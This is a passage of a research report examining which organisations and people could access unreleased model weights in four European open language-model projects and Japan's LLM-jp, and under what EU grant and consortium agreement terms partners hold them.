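No public document lists everyone who could copy the weights in any of the four European projects. The public partner lists contain 51 names: ten for OpenGPT-X, ten for EuroLLM-22B, eleven for TrustLLM and twenty for OpenEuroLLM. These are 44 different partners, because Forschungszentrum Jülich and the Fraunhofer institute IAIS are in three projects each, and AI Sweden, Aleph Alpha and the German AI association are in two each.

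The number of parties that held the weights before release was probably much smaller than the number of partners, because many partners did work that did not require the files. But a partner list can also omit a party that held them. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center stored EuroLLM-22B's weights during training, although it belongs to only one of the four projects, OpenEuroLLM.

### OpenGPT-X: ten partners, perhaps three to five holders

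All ten partners are German. Fraunhofer IAIS led the project with its sister institute IIS, and the other research partners were Jülich, TU Dresden and the AI research centre DFKI. The three companies were the cloud provider IONOS, the language-model developer Aleph Alpha, and ControlExpert, which processes motor insurance claims. The other two partners were the public broadcaster WDR and the KI Bundesverband, an association of AI companies. The two Fraunhofer institutes belong to the same research organisation, so counting parent bodies would give nine partners.

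Jülich and Fraunhofer IAIS clearly had the Teuken-7B weights. Jülich operates JUWELS, the supercomputer on which the team trained the model, and Fraunhofer controlled access to the base model after release.

TU Dresden very probably had access too, because it tested the trained models on skills such as reasoning and translation. The university describes its part as providing infrastructure alongside Jülich, helping to set up training and evaluation, and finding efficient ways to split the training across processors. The efficiency work did not need a trained model, since the speed of a run hardly depends on what the weights have learned. Dresden's staff could have run the tests through accounts at Jülich or on a copy in Dresden, so it is unclear whether the university ever had its own copy.

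The case that DFKI and Fraunhofer IIS had access to the weights is weaker. DFKI staff co-wrote the Teuken paper by Ali and colleagues, but a co-author may have worked only on text or test results. IIS led the project jointly with IAIS, but IIS engineers may not have handled the model.

The remaining five partners had less need for the weights. The project's aims included prototypes, but WDR or ControlExpert could have tried one by sending text to a model on someone else's machine. IONOS could have hosted a model, and Aleph Alpha had the skills to train one, but there is no sign that either did so for Teuken. The industry association had no obvious use for the weights. However, Fraunhofer IAIS said the project's technology would give the partners a basis for training their own models. That would be a reason to take a copy of the weights, although "technology" may have meant only code and methods.

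A reasonable guess is therefore that three to five parties held the weights before release. From November 2024 anyone, including the partners, could download the tuned models. Fraunhofer still gave out the base model only on request for some months after that, so a partner that already had it kept an advantage during that time.

### EuroLLM-22B: eight, ten or eleven names

The EuroLLM project's website lists eight organisations: Instituto Superior Técnico and Instituto de Telecomunicações in Portugal, the universities of Edinburgh, Amsterdam and Paris-Saclay, the Sorbonne, and two industrial partners, Unbabel and Naver Labs. The model card from utter-project lists ten developers, the same eight plus Aveni, a British AI company, and the Artefact Research Center, which belongs to a French consultancy.

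CentraleSupélec, an engineering school within Paris-Saclay, names an eleventh organisation, Diabolocom, in *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe*. Diabolocom is a French call-centre software company that employs one of the doctoral students who worked on the model. The University of Edinburgh names only five partners and omits Instituto Superior Técnico, although it quotes André Martins, the Técnico professor who supervised the project's main engineers.

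The lists are not necessarily wrong, since Edinburgh presents its five as examples and a developer of one model is not quite the same as a member of the wider project. But the website is inconsistent, because Aveni's logo appears at the bottom of the page while Aveni is missing from the list of organisations above it. If the partners do not agree on how many took part, an outsider can hardly use their numbers to count who had the files.

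The evidence about who did the training is a little better. According to CentraleSupélec, two doctoral students from its MICS laboratory, Hippolyte Gisserot-Boukhlef and Nicolas Boizard, worked closely with a Lisbon team whose key members included Miguel Moura Ramos and Duarte Alves. Ramos, Alves and Gisserot-Boukhlef are the first three of the technical report's 18 authors. These three are the most likely to have had accounts on MareNostrum 5, where the team trained the model on 400 graphics processors. If they did, two universities had account holders, and the Barcelona centre also had access as the machine's operator. Any of the others may also have had access, particularly for tuning and testing.

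Exclusive access ended earlier than the February 2026 technical report suggests. Edinburgh announced on 16 December 2025 that the model was already available on Hugging Face, and the base model's name, EuroLLM-22B-2512, fits that date.

The next EuroLLM models may involve another supercomputer operator. The project has two million processor-hours on Jupiter, a supercomputer at Jülich, to add speech, images and video from 2026. Jülich is already a partner in the other three projects. If EuroLLM trains on Jupiter, Jülich will store EuroLLM's unreleased weights too, even if it doesn't join the project.

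### TrustLLM: eleven partners and an unnamed training team

The Norwegian university NTNU lists all eleven partners on its *TrustLLM* page. Four are universities (Linköping, Copenhagen, Iceland and NTNU, through its research centre NorwAI) and five are research institutes (Fraunhofer and Jülich in Germany, AI Sweden, the Alexandra Institute in Denmark and TNO in the Netherlands). The other two are the Icelandic language-technology company Miðeind and the German AI association.

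The project almost certainly has eleven participants. AI Sweden's project page lists only ten because it leaves out the association. AI Sweden's *Unique language model expertise strengthens Swedish and European independence* (2025) gives eleven, as does GTS, a Danish group of research institutes, which counts the Alexandra Institute and ten others.

It is less certain who trained the 7.8B model. CORDIS gives its size and training data but does not name the team. AI Sweden says its role is to develop and train the foundation models, so it is the obvious candidate. According to Helmholtz, Jülich works on extending the models to longer inputs. This normally involves the weights, because a model has to be trained to use longer inputs. AI Sweden and Jülich are therefore the partners most likely to have held its weights.

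The machine was probably MareNostrum 5 again. NTNU expected the project to use a supercomputer in Barcelona for its first phase, and *Beyond IceBERT* (2026), a TrustLLM paper on small Icelandic models, acknowledges the EU's supercomputing body for access to MareNostrum 5. The paper also shows that people working on Icelandic could use the project's computing time. If they shared an allocation with the team that trained the 7.8B model, they may have been able to read its files. But large projects often have several allocations, and the paper does not connect the Icelandic work to the 7.8B training run.

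The adapters for Icelandic and Faroese may not all be evidence of access to TrustLLM's weights, because a partner could have trained some of them on a model that anyone can download. According to the project's list of results on CORDIS, the adapters are for "existing LLMs" as well as TrustLLM's own. The list also includes training code and datasets, but no release of the 7.8B weights.

CORDIS also lists applications, including a chatbot for information about medicines and an Icelandic question-answering service. Their developers needed a model, but they did not need the weights file if another partner ran the model for them. It is also unclear whether these applications used the 7.8B model.

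The bank DNB and the media group Schibsted are members of NorwAI but are not on the partner list. Both volunteered to examine the models in their organisations. If they ran the models on their own machines before any release, they held the weights, but they could have used the models through a web page instead. The University of the Faroe Islands is also outside the partnership, though its work on Faroese gives it no particular need for the weights.

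### OpenEuroLLM: twenty partners and a model trained in public

OpenEuroLLM is the largest of the four, with a budget of €34 million, according to AI Sweden. Charles University listed 20 partners in nine countries at the launch. Eleven were universities or research organisations, five were companies (AMD Silo AI, Aleph Alpha Research, ellamind, LightOn and Prompsit), and four were supercomputing centres in Spain, Italy, Finland and the Netherlands.

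Even this count is uncertain. *OpenEuroLLM*, a set of slides by the project's coordinator (Hajič, 2025), gives five supercomputing centres, presumably including Jülich. The project's website, *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* (OpenEuroLLM), now also shows the logo of ELDA, a French distributor of language data that was not on the original list.

In OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), Hajič thanks "especially the core partners" for the first year's results. He does not name them, but the published roles give a fair idea of who they are:

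- The University of Turku provides the technical lead, Sampo Pyysalo, according to OpenEuroLLM (2025).
- AI Sweden coordinates the work on tokenizers and post-training.
- The ELLIS Institute Tübingen leads evaluation and also works on instruction tuning.
- The University of Tübingen contributes to training and evaluation through its AI centre.
- AMD Silo AI leads the project jointly with Charles University.

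The first four have tasks that would normally involve the weights. Leading a project normally wouldn't, but AMD Silo AI has built language models and may well do technical work here. There is little evidence about whether most of the other partners have access.

OpenEuroLLM released its first official model, Prelude 9B, late. *OELLM's Deliverables* (OpenEuroLLM) sets a due date of 31 July 2026 for the first models, and *Prelude 9B* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the release to 3 December. The model has 9.1 billion weights and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens using Leonardo, a supercomputer run by the Italian partner CINECA. The final models are due in January 2028.

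Many of Prelude's weights were public before its release. In July 2026, while the model was still training, anyone could download intermediate checkpoints from OpenEuroLLM, each a complete 18 GB model. The training program saved a checkpoint every 2,400 steps, or about 20 billion tokens, though the project may not have published all of them. *Communication, Dissemination and Exploitation Strategy* (Ramírez Sánchez, 2025) had included intermediate checkpoints in the release plan a year earlier.

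The number of holders matters much less here because a partner with access to Leonardo was ahead of the public only by the time it took to convert and upload each checkpoint. The last fifth of training may be an exception. During this phase, the program gradually reduced the size of its adjustments to the weights, which usually improves a model noticeably. The checkpoints available in July all came from before this phase. The finished release includes versions from before and after it, but it is unclear whether the public could download any from the middle of it during training.

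OpenEuroLLM still has some unreleased weights. In its announcement, *Prelude 9B*, it promised an instruction-tuned version within weeks. AI Sweden coordinates post-training, so it probably has early copies. Its *OpenEuroLLM takes the next step for European AI sovereignty* (2026) describes plans to improve the models' reasoning and handling of long texts. Once the base checkpoints were public, the tuning team could begin this work without special access and only needed to keep its own results private.

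OpenEuroLLM's results page, *Prelude 9B*, reports that a larger model with 32 billion weights is also in training. The project has computing time on Leonardo, LUMI, Jupiter and MareNostrum 5, and has built tools to train and evaluate models on different European machines. If it moves checkpoints between these machines, up to four operators could store unreleased weights. All four are partners, so the partner list would cover them, at least in this case.

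### Two employers, new owners

Diabolocom is connected to EuroLLM through CIFRE, a French scheme in which a company employs a doctoral student who does research with a public laboratory. Boizard was a CIFRE student at Diabolocom, and Gisserot-Boukhlef was one at Artefact. Both worked with the MICS laboratory and co-wrote the technical report, but the model card names only Artefact, not Diabolocom, as a developer.

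A computing centre gives an account to a person, and the account works the same way whichever employer that person is working for. The company would get its own copy of the weights only if the student downloaded a checkpoint to a company server or laptop. Nothing suggests that either student did this, but the partner list wouldn't show it if they had.

Senior researchers have double roles too. Alexandra Birch is a professor at Edinburgh and a co-founder of Aveni. Pierre Colombo of Paris-Saclay is also chief science officer of Equall.AI, a legal technology start-up that is not on any of the EuroLLM lists. Adding Equall.AI to CentraleSupélec's eleven names gives twelve organisations connected to the people who built the model. This is not a count of organisations that hold the weights, and it would be unfair to treat Equall.AI as a holder merely because Colombo works there.

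Projects can also share researchers. Mehdi Ali and Michael Fromm, who led the Teuken paper, have also written papers that CORDIS lists as TrustLLM results. AI Sweden and Fraunhofer IAIS work together in TrustLLM and OpenEuroLLM, and on their own project, EuroLinguaGPT, to train models for all the EU's official languages. A researcher at either institute could have weights from several projects on the same server.

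A count by country would also miss two foreign parent companies. Kowatek's *Open source LLMs hit Europe's digital sovereignty roadmap* reports that AMD, the American chip company, bought Silo AI for $665 million in 2024. The purchase came before OpenEuroLLM started, so the other partners knew about it, and the company's name in the partner list makes it obvious, but the list gives its country as Finland. Naver Labs, a French laboratory in EuroLLM, is part of a South Korean internet company.

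A parent company does not automatically receive its subsidiary's files. If the subsidiary's engineers only have accounts on a public supercomputer, the subsidiary's sale may not change who has access in practice. If they keep checkpoints on the company's own servers, the new owner's administrators may be able to read them once the two companies merge their computer systems. The owner could also ask for a copy, though the subsidiary's contracts might not allow it to provide one.

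Unbabel is on all four lists for EuroLLM, and Aleph Alpha took part in OpenGPT-X before joining OpenEuroLLM through Aleph Alpha Research. None of the projects' lists names an owner for either company, so the lists would stay the same if either were sold. To find out who could reach the files on a given date, someone would have to check who owned the company on that date and what it had stored.

For now the practical effect is probably small. Anyone can download the finished EuroLLM-22B without buying Unbabel, or Prelude without buying Aleph Alpha. A buyer could gain only unpublished versions, such as checkpoints from EuroLLM's training or the early Teuken base model, and it is not known whether either company kept any.

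### What is documented for each project

The last five rows follow the five levels of involvement, and all of them describe the period before public release.

| | OpenGPT-X (Teuken-7B) | EuroLLM-22B | TrustLLM (7.8B) | OpenEuroLLM (Prelude 9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Germany | Portugal, UK, France, Netherlands | Six | Nine |
| Who trained the model | Fraunhofer IAIS with other partners; full team unknown | Probably Lisbon and CentraleSupélec; full team unknown | Probably AI Sweden, with help from Jülich | Technical lead at Turku; full team unknown |
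| Where | Jülich | Barcelona | Probably Barcelona | CINECA, Italy |
| Members | 10 | 8, 10 or 11 | 11 | 20 at launch; current number uncertain |
| Interface users | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Account holders | Number unknown | Number unknown | Number unknown | Number unknown |
| Organisations with their own copy | Jülich as operator; others unknown | Barcelona centre as operator; others unknown | Probably Barcelona centre as operator; others unknown | CINECA as operator; anyone who downloaded the public checkpoints |
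| Licensees | Base model available on request from Fraunhofer; number unknown | None known | None known | None known; public checkpoints needed no approval |

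## How many parties have access in Japan's LLM-jp?

LLM-jp is much larger than any of the European projects, but only a small share of its members could copy a model before its release. In July 2026 it had more than 2,800 participants from over 700 institutions, while the centre at the National Institute of Informatics (NII) that builds the models had 149 people. There seems to be no public count of those with access to unreleased weights. The available evidence suggests that dozens of people, perhaps slightly more than a hundred, have access to any one model before release, and that two or three organisations hold copies.

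### From 30 researchers to 2,800 participants

LLM-jp grew from about 30 researchers in May 2023 to more than 1,400 participants by June 2024, according to a lecture by NII's director-general, Sadao Kurohashi, which has the same title as the project's paper, *LLM-jp*. NII counted over 1,900 that December, and NII's *生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発*, a summary of the centre's research, has more than 2,700 for 1 April 2026. 黒橋 (2026), in *「生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発拠点形成事業」令和7年度実績報告*, gave the July figures to a committee of the education ministry. (黒橋 is Kurohashi's name in Japanese.)

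Many of these people take little part. According to 黒橋's totals, average attendance at the regular study meetings fell from 146 in the financial year that began in April 2024 to 96 in the following year, and to 78 at the three meetings from April to June 2026. Membership roughly doubled over the same period.

The working groups do more of the research, but they are large too. Sekine (2025), in *「LLMの安全性ベンチマークをAll Japan & One Teamで構築するプロジェクト」へのお誘い*, counted 276 people, about a ninth of the membership, in the safety group's space on Slack, the chat service that LLM-jp uses for most of its activities. Many may only follow the discussion, and even active members can write test questions or examples of safe answers without handling a model's weights.

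### The institutions on the list

LLM-jp's *Members*, the project's public list, has 303 different names, if Chiba University, which appears twice, counts once.

| Type of institution | Names on the list |
|---|---|
| Inter-university research institutes, including NII | 3 |
| Universities | 57 |
| Public research institutes | 6 |
| Companies | 220 |
| Non-profits, local governments, volunteers and others | 17 |

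That is less than half of the 700 institutions in Kurohashi's report. The list gives the membership as more than 2,600, so it is a little older than the report, but a few months can't explain a gap this large. Some institutions may have preferred to stay off a public list, or the higher figure may count departments separately.

The companies include the Japanese arms of several foreign cloud providers, among them Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and China's Alibaba Cloud. They also include Microsoft and the American chip companies NVIDIA, Intel, Cerebras and SambaNova, as well as Japanese companies that develop their own language models, such as Preferred Networks and SB Intuitions. An organization may be on the list only because one employee joined the Slack workspace. Some entries are openly informal, such as a group of volunteers who work for Kyoto's prefectural government.

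### What joining gives a member

A new laboratory or company team joins LLM-jp through a representative, who fills in an online application form (*LLM 勉強会参加申請フォーム*). The form asks for the applicant's affiliation, reasons for joining and possible contribution, and requires agreement to the project's policy. If LLM-jp approves the application, it sends an invitation to Slack. The representative then manages colleagues' participation, and those colleagues ask an existing member for an invitation instead of applying. LLM-jp's staff may therefore know little about many of the people in the workspace.

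LLM-jp has few requirements for joining. According to LLM-jp, members must be at least 16, because Slack's terms require it, and those still at high school need a parent's consent. Members also accept an anti-harassment policy, and the steering committee can ask people to leave if they disrupt the group. Neither the form nor the joining page mentions accounts on the training machines or access to unreleased models, so joining almost certainly gives access only to the discussion, and access to the weights takes a separate step.

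On mdx, the academic cloud where LLM-jp trained its first models, that step includes an identity check. Users normally log in through GakuNin, a login system that Japanese universities share. Anyone without a GakuNin account can apply to mdx for a local one, which uses two-factor authentication. Applicants whose organisation does not list them on its website must send a copy of an identity document. The check confirms who someone is, but LLM-jp presumably decides whom to admit to its part of the cloud.

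Members could also use some models without an account of this kind. The contributors' list in *LLM-jp* credits Hirokazu Kiyomaru with a "model playground" inside Slack, and three other people with a web version. Anyone who used these was only an interface user. It is unclear whether the playgrounds ever offered unreleased models. If they did, hundreds of people could have tried a model before its release without holding its weights.

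NII describes shared data and computing as a basis for cooperation within LLM-jp, and some outside members get accounts on the large computers. For example, NII ran a contest for tuning its models and gave the teams computing time on ABCI between November 2025 and March 2026, according to its *ABCI 3.0開発加速利用 （2025年度）成果概要（公開用）*. Six teams received time in the open-ended category alone.

NII was also using ABCI for LLM-jp-4 in those months, but the contest teams probably couldn't read the new model's checkpoints. NII reported the contest and the LLM-jp-4 training as separate ABCI projects, and if each had its own group directory, accounts in one project could not be used to open the other's files. The contest teams also had no obvious need for unreleased weights, since they could tune a published model.

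### The 149 people at NII's centre

NII set up its Research and Development Center for Large Language Models in April 2024. The centre is a much better place to look for holders than the membership list. It started with about 30 researchers and developers. Kurohashi (2025), in *LLM-jp/NII-LLMC*, gave about 20 project researchers and 50 research assistants for that November. By 16 July 2026 there were 31 and 60, and 黒橋 gave this breakdown of the whole staff:

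| Role | People |
|---|---|
| Director and two deputies | 3 |
| Senior scientists | 9 |
| Researchers, including the 31 project researchers | 43 |
| Visiting and guest researchers | 8 |
| Technical staff | 16 |
| Research assistants | 60 |
| Clerical staff | 10 |

The ten clerical staff have no obvious reason to open a weights file, which leaves 139 people. Many of them could do their work with published models. For example, researchers at the centre study how models represent Japanese and English internally, which requires weights, but not necessarily unreleased ones. The number of people with access to a particular unreleased model is therefore probably well below 139.

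The research assistants are graduate students, some of them presumably enrolled at other universities. Their accounts would not make those universities holders, just as employing a doctoral student on EuroLLM did not make Diabolocom one. The assistants also leave, so more people have had access over the project's lifetime than are on the staff at any one time. According to 黒橋, more than half of the participating students go on to research and development jobs in companies, and some intern at AI companies such as Sakana AI and Preferred Networks while still studying.

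The staff list can also leave out people who hold the weights. A professor at another university who leads a working group may have an account without being on NII's staff. The centre did not exist when LLM-jp trained its first model in 2023, so everyone who handled those weights belonged to another part of NII or to another institution.

### Who had accounts on the training machines

*LLM-jp* lists each contributor's task on the project's first two models, which is the best evidence of which individuals had access. Eleven people trained or tuned models, or ran the experiments that produced them. Another seven set up or managed the machines, or worked out how to run the training software on them. These 18 people, just over 1% of the 1,500 participants at the time, very probably had accounts on the training system.

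At least 18 people had access, though some of them may have had access to only one of the two models. Three more people evaluated the second set of models, possibly on the same cluster, and others may have had accounts that they hardly used. The later models are much bigger, and a larger team has worked on them.

Jun Suzuki of Tohoku University was one of the two people who trained the first model. Kenjiro Taura and Yohei Kuga of the University of Tokyo helped set up the machines, as did Rio Yokota of what is now the Institute of Science Tokyo. At least three universities therefore had staff with access to the weights, but it is unclear whether any of them kept its own copy.

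At least one company, Retrieva, may belong on this list. Satoru Katsumata trained versions of the models for safety, and LLM-jp's *Resources*, an index of the project's talks, lists a speaker named Katsumata, very likely the same person, as affiliated with Retrieva, a Japanese company that is also on the membership list. But the first model had been public since October 2023, so Katsumata may have worked only with weights that anyone could download.

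The safety researchers apparently had early access to the second model. Sekine's slides compare its answers to a question about brutal methods of murder before and after safety training. The slide seems to date the original model to January 2024, a version tuned on 244 safety examples to February, and one tuned on 900 to May. LLM-jp released the model on 30 April. If the dates are right, someone was tuning it for safety at least two months before the public could download it. Safety tuning is a sensible reason for early access, and it needs only a few of the group's 276 members.

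The official reports on publicly funded computing identify who was responsible for the computing time, but none of them gives the number of users. *オープンかつ日本語に強いGPT-3級大規模言語モデルの構築・事業成果概要*, a results sheet on the 172B model published by NEDO, a government technology agency, names one organisation as responsible for the work, NII's parent body, the Research Organization of Information and Systems. For LLM-jp-4, NII's report on its use of ABCI names only the institute and Kurohashi. NII reported on another research project there in the same way.

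### The companies and institutes that run the machines

LLM-jp has used at least four computing services, so their operators make up a large share of the organisations that have stored its unreleased models.

| Model | Where LLM-jp trained it | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| First two 13B models | mdx | Nine universities and two institutes |
| Trial of a 175B model | ABCI | National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) |
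| 172B model, first 0.4 trillion tokens | Google Cloud | Google |
| 172B model, remaining 1.7 trillion tokens | Rented cloud machines | SAKURA Internet |
| LLM-jp-4 8B and 32B-A3B | ABCI | AIST |
| LLM-jp-4 305B-A29B, still in training as of July 2026 | Rented cloud machines | SAKURA Internet |

The operators of mdx, in the first row, are the hardest to count. *学認アカウントで利用する学術情報基盤mdx* (空閑, 2022) lists eleven: the universities of Hokkaido, Tohoku, Tsukuba, Tokyo, Nagoya, Kyoto, Osaka and Kyushu, the Tokyo Institute of Technology, NII and AIST. They should not all be counted as holders, because the machine stood on a University of Tokyo campus and most of the other institutions probably had no administrators who could read its disks. A second machine arrived at Osaka University in March 2024, according to Sakakura and Arima's *データ活用社会創成プラットフォーム「mdx」 2025 年度現状報告*. LLM-jp had already published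 its first model by then, so for that model it makes more sense to count one operator, with Tokyo as the host.

The cloud's operators and its customer also overlapped. Yohei Kuga (空閑) presented mdx on behalf of the university's computing centre in 2022 and later managed LLM-jp's environment on it. Kuga also set up fast storage for the project that started the 172B model. Adding the operator's administrators to LLM-jp's own could therefore count the same people twice.

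Two operators probably stored a checkpoint from LLM-jp's 175B trial. LLM-jp ran the trial on ABCI from late 2023, but its public instructions for its model-building group include an example that converts a 175B checkpoint, saved at step 21,000, in the same main folder as the models on mdx. The team had probably copied the checkpoint from ABCI to mdx.

The 172B model clearly had two hosts, since its training moved from Google Cloud to SAKURA Internet. According to NEDO, government support for the Google phase ended on 15 August 2024. Unless NII encrypted the files, both companies held unreleased weights. NII was the third organisation with access, because it controlled the rented machines.

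There is a stronger case for counting the two cloud providers, Google and SAKURA Internet, among the organisations that could have copied the weights than for counting most of the 220 companies that joined LLM-jp. This doesn't mean that anyone at either provider looked at the model. Cloud providers have strong commercial reasons to leave their customers' files alone, and they normally limit which employees can reach them.

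NII was due to start training the largest model in the table on 256 of SAKURA Internet's processors in July 2026 and to finish by the end of March 2027. If the work is on schedule, SAKURA Internet is storing checkpoints of the model, which has 305 billion weights. Each copy takes up about 610 GB, excluding the data needed to resume training. In that case, only NII and SAKURA Internet are certain to have access. The project can still use ABCI and mdx this year, so there could be more copies if researchers tune or test the model there.

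There may be other hosts. LLM-jp's *Acknowledgment* thanks Amazon Web Services Japan, Toshiba's research centre and the software company Fixstars for their support, but doesn't specify whether that support was computing time, money or something else.

### Work that may stay closed

LLM-jp and NII's centre have slightly different policies on openness. In the June 2024 lecture, *LLM-jp*, Kurohashi described LLM-jp as completely open, but said that some of the centre's activities might be closed, such as data development and joint research with companies. A company working with the centre could therefore receive a model that ordinary LLM-jp members never see. However, Kurohashi gave no example, and the closed part could just as well be a company's data rather than a model.

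黒橋 shows that the centre has links with more than a dozen Japanese universities and public bodies, ranging from joint research to looser cooperation. NII has also signed memoranda with research institutes in China, South Korea, Brazil and India. The Indian memorandum covers mathematical reasoning and models for science. None of this shows that a partner has received unreleased weights, and foreign institutes can download most of LLM-jp's models to study.

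Closed models are most likely in medicine. Researchers have already built a Japanese medical model on top of LLM-jp's, and published a version trained only on text that has no usage restrictions. From April 2026, they plan to work with companies and leading hospitals on real clinical data. A model trained on patients' records could reveal some of them, so its developers might never be able to publish it. The hospitals and companies that use it may still need copies, in which case they would hold unreleased weights even if they had not joined LLM-jp.

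## Under what agreements do partners hold the weights?

European partners usually hold unreleased weights under several agreements at once. Outsiders can read the standard versions, but rarely the ones that a project signed. Under the standard versions, a partner can use another partner's model free of charge if it needs the model for its project work, but has a much weaker claim if it wants the model for its own product. In Japan, LLM-jp asks little of the people who join. NII's strict terms for its 172B base model bind people who apply for the model, but probably not those who already had it.

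### Four layers of rules

In a European project, the grant agreement, the consortium agreement, a computing centre's terms of use and a licence can all apply to the same weights file. The centre's terms bind the people and projects with accounts on its machine. The licence binds people who obtain the model under the developers' terms, usually after release.

A consortium agreement can't contradict the grant agreement, according to the European IP Helpdesk's *Consortium Agreements* (2026), slides from a European Commission advice service. The grant agreement sets the minimum access partners must give each other, and they can agree to more.

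### What the grant agreement provides

EuroLLM and TrustLLM both have Horizon Europe grants. The organisations those grants fund, which EU contracts call beneficiaries, therefore signed some version of the programme's model grant agreement, the European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026). The current text dates from June 2026, long after both projects began, so the versions they signed may differ in detail.

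The agreement defines results as anything the project produces, including data and information in any form, whether or not the law protects it. Model weights clearly fit this definition, and they belong to the beneficiary that generates them. Neither the funder nor the consortium as a body becomes an owner, according to the European Science Foundation's handbook *Guidelines for Addressing Intellectual Property Challenges*.

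Beneficiaries own a result jointly if they generated it together and can't establish who contributed what or separate the parts to protect them legally. A model that staff from two institutes trained on one cluster would probably be a joint result, since nobody could tell which weights each institute contributed. It is less clear whether a partner that supplied only text owns a share. Its text influenced the weights, but supplying material for a result isn't obviously the same as generating it. Partners can avoid this dispute by naming an owner in advance. Either way, they must list the owners of their results in the final report to the funder, so the Commission should learn who owns TrustLLM's 7.8B model even if the public doesn't.

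A beneficiary that doesn't own the model can request access rights, which are free if it needs the model for its own project tasks. If it needs the model to exploit its own results, the owner must grant access on "fair and reasonable conditions", which may include a fee. Exploitation covers research outside the project as well as commercial products. The default deadline for such requests is one year after the project ends. If TrustLLM kept that default, its partners can request access to the 7.8B model until the end of October 2027.

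Beneficiaries that received Horizon Europe money must also give EU institutions free access to their results for making and monitoring EU policy, but not for commercial use. An EU body that used this right to obtain an unreleased model could hold the weights without having joined the consortium.

The confidentiality rule covers only material that someone has identified in writing as sensitive, so it does not cover an unmarked checkpoint. A beneficiary may share sensitive material with its own staff or other participants if they need it for the project and have a duty to keep it confidential. The agreement also requires beneficiaries to make their results public as soon as feasible, unless intellectual property, security rules or legitimate interests prevent it.

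### The operator of the machine

Beneficiaries must extend the grant's confidentiality duties to their subcontractors and to associated partners, which carry out project tasks without charging the grant. But the model grant agreement has no such requirement for third parties that contribute equipment or services free of charge. If a supercomputing centre donates computing time, any duty to keep a sensitive checkpoint confidential has to come from somewhere else, most likely the centre's own terms.

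The Barcelona centre's position in EuroLLM is even less certain. The EU's supercomputing body supported the project separately, so the centre may have had no role under the Horizon Europe grant. A centre's terms of use normally cover who may have an account and what they may do with it. Because these terms govern use of the centre's machine, they mostly stop applying to a file once a user has copied it to another machine.

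### The usual template for partners

Consortium agreements usually start from a template such as DESCA, according to the European IP Helpdesk's *Your Guide to Intellectual Property Management in Horizon Europe*. DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024) contains several optional clauses, and partners are invited to adapt the rest.

Projects rarely publish the consortium agreements they sign. Two exceptions are the agreement of DE-CONSPIRATOR (2023), a project on the suppression of information, which is available online, and the *Commercial Grade Items Acceptation Methodology Consortium Agreement* (2026), which is in the Czech public contracts register. Both follow DESCA. For TrustLLM, CORDIS lists a project handbook and an intellectual property management plan among the public documents, but not the consortium agreement. DESCA therefore shows what partners can demand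 under common defaults, but a particular project may have agreed on something else.

The choice of template can affect how many organisations end up with the weights. Partners that use the car industry's EUCAR template or the MCARD template from the trade association DIGITALEUROPE can agree in advance to treat access requests as already made or granted. Both templates can also let a partner pass confidential information to its affiliates automatically. Under DESCA, which is stricter, each partner asks for access in writing and shows why it needs it.

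### A partner that wants the base model for a product

Suppose a research institute has trained a base model but not released it, and a company in the same consortium wants the latest checkpoint to tune a customer-service assistant and sell it. Under DESCA, the company's rights depend mainly on why it needs the model.

| Purpose | What the company must show | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Its own task in the project | Without the checkpoint, the task would be impossible, significantly delayed or significantly more expensive | Free |
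| Exploiting its own project results | Without the checkpoint, this would be technically or legally impossible | Fair and reasonable terms, or free if the partners chose that option |
| Anything else | It has no right to the checkpoint | Whatever the owner accepts |

If the project plan makes the company responsible for instruction tuning, the company can easily justify access for that work. But partners may use results only for the purpose for which they received access, so the company has to make a second request to use the same copy for the product.

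The company's request for the institute's model may well fail, because the company must show that it can't exploit its own results without that model. Wanting a good base model is not enough. If its result is a set of example conversations, it could tune a public model on them instead. It would have a much stronger case if its result were an adapter for the institute's model. A language partner in a project like TrustLLM could be in this position.

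If the institute is about to publish the model, the company may only need to wait and download the public release. By default, the institute must give the other partners 45 days' notice of a publication, and a partner with a justified objection can request a delay of up to 90 days.

If the company has a right to the checkpoint, the institute can still require the company to use it only for the agreed purpose and keep it confidential. The company can't license the model to others without permission. DESCA's drafters also warn partners not to give third parties direct access to someone else's results unless the owner agrees. The company could therefore probably sell answers from a model on its own servers, but it couldn't send customers the weights.

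This depends partly on whether weights count as software. DESCA defines software as sequences of instructions for a computer, whereas weights are numbers that a program uses, so they probably don't count. If they did, the company would have to accept the file in whatever form the institute had it. If the consortium also adopted DESCA's optional software module, a company with exploitation rights could distribute and sell machine-readable code as part of its products when it needed to do so to exploit its own results. Applied to weights, this could make every customer a holder. A consortium that trains models would do well to specify which rules apply to weights.

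A joint owner is in a stronger position than a partner that has to request access. Under one of DESCA's options, joint owners may use the model freely for non-commercial research and teaching. To use it in a product, they must give the other owners 45 days' notice and fair compensation. Under the other option, each joint owner may exploit the model as it sees fit, without asking or paying anyone. A company that helped to train the model might therefore need no access rights.

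### What the company must keep confidential

DESCA's main confidentiality clause applies only if the institute explicitly marked the checkpoint "confidential" or "sensitive" when handing it over. Training teams move files between folders every day, so a checkpoint could easily go unlabeled.

If the institute did mark the checkpoint, the company may use it only for the agreed purpose and may not pass it on without written consent. Only company staff who need the checkpoint may have it. The company must return or destroy its copies if the institute asks. These duties last until five years after the funder's final payment or until the institute publishes the model, whichever comes first.

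A partner also needs consent before giving marked information to anyone outside the agreement, even a subcontractor working on the project. Read strictly, this would include uploading the institute's checkpoint to a supercomputer or hosting platform whose operator hadn't signed. Many partners would probably regard the operator as a storage service rather than a recipient, and the template doesn't specify which it is.

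No partner may publish another partner's unpublished results without written approval, even if they are unmarked, so the company couldn't post the institute's unmarked checkpoint on Hugging Face. A private handover to a contractor is harder to classify, because it isn't a publication and the confidentiality clause doesn't cover an unmarked file. To object, the institute would have to argue that the company had exceeded the purpose of its access or granted a licence it had no right to grant.

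Under DESCA, a partner that breaches confidentiality can be liable for indirect losses such as lost profits, which the template otherwise generally excludes. The template also caps a partner's total liability at once or twice its share of the project's costs, unless it acted wilfully or with gross negligence. But it would be difficult to prove much financial loss for a model that the institute meant to give away.

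### Affiliates and departing partners

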